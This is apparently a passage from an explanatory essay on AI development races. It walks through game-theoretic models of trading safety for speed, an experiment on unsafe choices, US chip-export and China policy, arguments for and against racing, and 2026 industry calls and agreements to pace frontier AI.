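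Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture, partly because it leaves out the danger of racing. They use the numbers only to rank the outcomes, but treating them as real values shows how much a shared danger can change. Suppose that racing alone carries a 30 percent chance of a disaster that leaves both powers with nothing, and that the chance is 50 percent if both race. Racing alone is then worth 4 × 0.7 = 2.8, and racing together is worth 2 × 0.5 = 1. A should now hold back if B does, but should still race if B races. If *p* is A's confidence that B will hold back, A prefers to hold back when

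3*p* > 2.8*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.83.

Two governments facing the same technology and the same dangers will both hold back if each is 90 percent sure the other will, but both will race if each is only 80 percent sure. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman call this kind of situation a trust dilemma in "The Manhattan Trap" (2024).

### Trading safety for speed

The best-known model of an AI race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

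A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large *µ* means that skill matters much more than skimping on safety.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. But it also becomes more likely to cause a disaster in the cases it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the cost are equal:

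*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or *s* = 1 if this comes to more than 1. For two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, safety is 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50 percent.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so weaker teams take bigger risks. If everyone knows everything, the strongest team always wins. It chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team. At that level the second team no longer gains by cutting its own safety to get in front. Neither value can exceed 1. Averaging over all possible capabilities gives these risks of disaster:

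| Teams | Enmity | *µ* | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Extra teams usually add danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. With *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams take chances and the best of five is rarely weak. The risk is higher when teams know their own or each other's skill than when they know neither, because a team that knows it is weak will take chances, and so will a leader that can see a rival close behind.

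A team's enmity, *e*, depends on how much it thinks it would lose by coming second, so a team that expects the winner to take everything has an *e* close to 1. In the table, raising *e* from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster with two ignorant teams from zero to 50%, even though the technology is the same.

One team's belief that there will be a single winner is enough to raise the risk of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, but their reasoning also applies to two teams with different levels. Suppose *µ* = 1, neither team has any knowledge of capabilities, and one team has *e* = 1 while the other has *e* = 0.5. The first lowers its safety to 0.68. The second lowers its safety to 0.78, though it would have chosen full safety against a team like itself. The risk of disaster is then 28 percent.

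The model is very simple. Teams choose once and can't respond to each other, and the numbers don't describe any real laboratory. A later paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), assumes that losing is even worse, because the first country to build AGI ends the second one's sovereignty. It concludes that governments will rationally dismantle their safeguards if they see coming second as an infinite loss. That conclusion is almost built into the assumption, because no finite danger can outweigh an infinite loss.

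### When second place has value

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race with many rounds, in each of which the teams share the income from the AI market in proportion to their speed. A careful team competing with a reckless one that is 1.5 times as fast would earn 1/2.5, or 40 percent, of each round's income, even if it loses the final prize.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three identical companies to calculate how much the size of the prize matters. If there is no catastrophe, each keeps a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3*B*, so the winner ends up with four times as much as a loser. Arriving one year ahead of two equal rivals raises a company's chance of winning the prize, but only to 55 percent.

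Each company decides whether one more month of delay is worth it. It accepts the delay if this reduces the total hazard of catastrophe by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake, and *κ* measures how much a head start helps. With Gan's values, this is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25 percent a month. A common rule that maximised the companies' joint profits would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25 percent. The table shows how long the companies then take to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

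| Effect of a head start | Months taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as strong | 15 | 81% |
| Gan's main case | 18 | 75% |
| Half as strong | 29 | 49% |
| None | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 69 | 6% |

Halving the prize's share has the same effect as halving the value of a head start, because *κ* and *π* are multiplied together. If the prize were worth *B* instead of 3*B*, so that the winner got only twice as much as a loser, the companies would take 29 months instead of 18.

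Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose *κ* so that racing companies would spend half their compute on research, so these figures are not forecasts. But the model does show how strongly speed can depend on the expected prize. If every company immediately published its findings, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real publication is slower and less complete, but companies that expect rivals to copy them quickly should have less reason to race.

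Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms earn profits throughout the contest and change speed at any time. A firm's profits grow with its own AI's ability and shrink with its rival's. A disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible only when the more advanced AI is ahead of a safety threshold, which rises at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. Staying level with the threshold forever is better for both firms than racing forever if the hazard from racing is above

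(1 − *g*) × (growth rate of profits when both race).

If profits would grow by 20 percent a year in a race and safety advances at half of top speed, the dividing line is a hazard of 10 percent a year. Firms may still race when the hazard is higher, because each also gains by pulling ahead of the other. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the hazard is low, and only restraint is stable when it is high. In between, both are stable, and the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other.

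Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new abilities for a while. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that ignorance was safest. But Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can't use what they learn to punish a rival for speeding up, as Fudenberg and Koh's firms can. AI companies make new decisions with every system they build, so Fudenberg and Koh's analysis is probably the better guide to whether companies should be open about their progress.

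There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people playing in pairs. In each round, a "safe" choice moved a player one step forward. An "unsafe" choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more, but raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent.

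The two researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but players behaved the same at 60 and 90 percent. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. In a later, exploratory analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also took more risks, but this result was only just significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment doesn't test how people treat a danger they share with everyone.

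### Policies built on a race

American controls on chip exports are probably the most important policy influenced by the expectation of a single winner. The Biden administration introduced broad controls in October 2022. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* attributes the administration's strategy partly to the belief that the first country to reach AGI would dominate irreversibly. It traces the controls to a few officials, including Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford. After ChatGPT appeared, the idea of a decisive strategic advantage became popular in Washington, along with the ideas that AGI was close and would arrive suddenly. This is good evidence that officials held the belief, but it doesn't show how much the belief affected the controls, since a government might restrict chips with military uses anyway.

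The Trump administration also talks about a race, but often means something else by winning. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", begins with the claim that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". This claim is about how widely people use American technology, and it can be true even if nobody gets a decisive lead. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, who was the White House's AI czar, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack", and preferred Chinese AI running on American chips to China making its own. People who want to win the race can therefore argue either for withholding chips from China or for selling them.

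Officials have also used the race as a reason to accept more risk at home. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This is almost exactly the trade-off between speed and safety in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Companies have used the argument that America must not fall behind China to ask for money and lighter rules. Transformer recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the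 lead on AI". When the government asked for comments on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including in its request for looser copyright rules on training data. Such statements are weak evidence of what executives believe, because the argument helps them whether or not they believe it. Transformer's article is not neutral, since its author is writing an academic paper that criticises the idea of a race.

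In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety. It promised that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to AGI first, it would stop competing and help that project. As an example of being close, it gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise would lower enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, because OpenAI would share in a rival's success. But OpenAI itself decides whether a rival shares its values, and if several companies reach that threshold together, it is unclear which one OpenAI should help.

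### What China's government wants

China's official plans mostly describe AI as a technology to spread through the economy. According to Transformer, the government's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It focuses on getting industries to use AI, above all to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need.

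Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, want to build AGI. But Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and some think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

Rendall and colleagues likewise conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. The evidence for this is fairly good for current policy but much weaker for future policy. Published plans don't reveal secret projects. Spreading existing AI also suits China while it is short of advanced chips, so its preference might change if it had more of them. It might also change if China became convinced that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage.

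American policy may be helping to convince it. Samm Sacks, of the research organisation New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. One Chinese participant pointed out that its opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

Such perceptions can be far from the truth, as they were in the Cold War "missile gap." After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence forecast that it could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped lower the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the United States was well ahead. Correcting the estimate did not stop the race. The United States went on to build 1,000 Minuteman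 missiles, and the Soviet Union later built a very large force of its own, though the mistaken belief was only one cause of the build-up.

A mistake about AI might last longer, because satellites can photograph data centres but not the models inside them. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that existing measures of its abilities are imprecise.

### Arguments for and against racing

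Supporters of racing argue that if AGI gives its owner a decisive advantage and an authoritarian government gets it first, that government could make its rule permanent and worldwide. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which opposes racing, traces this security argument to the older idea that a much stronger power keeps the peace, because it has no need to fight and its rivals don't dare to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe two other reasons supporters give. One is that racing would bring AGI's benefits, such as cures for diseases, sooner. The other is that safety researchers may need very capable models to study and to work with, so slowing AI down could slow safety research too.

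The law professors Arbel and Tokson deny that such a prize exists. They argue that competition in AI has no finish line unless one side permanently disables the other by conquest, destruction or threats. They also think that moving faster speeds up rivals, because each success shows them what works, as OpenAI's first reasoning model did for DeepSeek. They concede that a few technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the machines that print the finest chips, have kept their leaders ahead for decades. But they attribute those leads to factories, capital and manufacturing experience, whereas AI methods spread through papers, paid access to models and people changing jobs.

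Katzke and Futerman accept that AGI would let one country dominate all others, which is the usual argument for racing to build it, but they argue that the stronger this argument is, the more dangerous the race becomes. A rival that expects to be dominated has a strong reason to attack first, even if attacking would do it great harm. Racing also leaves each side less time to make sure it can control what it builds. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues that people have greatly overstated the race for a decisive advantage, and that repeating this story could bring such a race about.

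These objections can't all be fully right, because Arbel and Tokson say the prize is small and Katzke and Futerman say it is enormous. Together, though, they cover both possibilities. If advances leak within months, a country gains little by racing and loses little by holding back. If one advance could be decisive, racing may lead to war or a loss of control. Neither argument proves that one country can safely hold back while another races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that racing may be justified if the opponent is certain to race, but they think it is implausible that China is certain to, and that one country's actions can change the other's decision.

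### Strategies for local advances

If most advances are local, or spread quickly, a country has less reason to stake everything on one breakthrough. It can be behind in one use of AI and ahead in another, and much of the benefit goes to whoever uses existing systems well. This favours training people, collecting good data in particular industries and helping ordinary firms adopt AI, as China's plan does. Arbel and Tokson similarly suggest that the United States aim to offer AI that is more useful, reliable and safe, with normal regulation. Mistakes are also easier to correct under this strategy, because backing the wrong use of AI wastes some money, while skipping safety tests to win a race may do damage that a government can't undo.

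In "Shaping the Terrain of AI Competition" (2020), Tim Hwang proposed that democracies try to influence which advances happen. He argued that authoritarian governments have a built-in advantage in methods that need huge amounts of personal data, because they can collect it with few restrictions. He therefore recommended that democracies fund methods that need less of it, such as learning from simulations or from a few examples, and methods that fit democratic values, such as training on private data without gathering it in one place.

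The plan depends on advances being local, so that they help democracies more than China. A method for learning from few examples would help a democracy catch up where it lacks data, but if it worked everywhere and researchers published it, China could use it too. Since 2020, data about citizens has also come to look less important than Hwang expected. Compute has been a large part of the American lead, and language models learn mostly from text that anyone can collect. Methods that protect privacy or make a model's decisions easier to explain are a safer choice, because they are worth having even if they give no country an advantage.

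### Attempts to slow down together

In 2026 many people at the leading companies began to ask for a way out of the race. On 28 July employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,324 signatories by Willison's count, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The difficulty, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), was that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone.

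In September, Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. This was a considerable change for Amodei, who had earlier argued that democracies should use chip controls to stay ahead of authoritarian countries.

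The first agreement that followed did not address the speed of AI development. On 29 September the chip company Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta) joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". In Gan's model, such an accord doesn't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up. Better safety work would still lower the risk, but companies would offset part of the benefit by going faster.

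*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposed principles for a law that would require companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and let independent evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block dangerous training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei also revealed that Anthropic had delayed training. OpenAI proposed its own limits the same month.

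Fudenberg and Koh's results support the proposal for evaluators, who would make it harder for a company to hide a sudden advance. The waiting period is harder to defend if only American companies observe it. In early December the best Chinese open-weight model was about 93 days behind the best public American one, so one waiting period could use up most of that lead. The loss might be smaller, because followers that learn from the leader's models would have less to copy.

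*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November plan met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Axios reported that Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that the company would be shaping the rules to suit itself. Strict rules can protect established companies, since a small competitor may not be able to afford the tests. But Amodei's plan would also restrict Anthropic, and a rule can benefit the company that proposes it and still reduce a real danger.

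Slowing down together may also be illegal. The Associated Press reported that on 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which now includes xAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an unlawful agreement between competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

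Gan's model helps explain why competition law is relevant. The common rule in his model sets the speed that is best for the companies as a group, and it leaves out what customers lose when better products arrive late. It also leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, which could justify going even slower. A government could consider both harms, but a US law would not bind laboratories in China.
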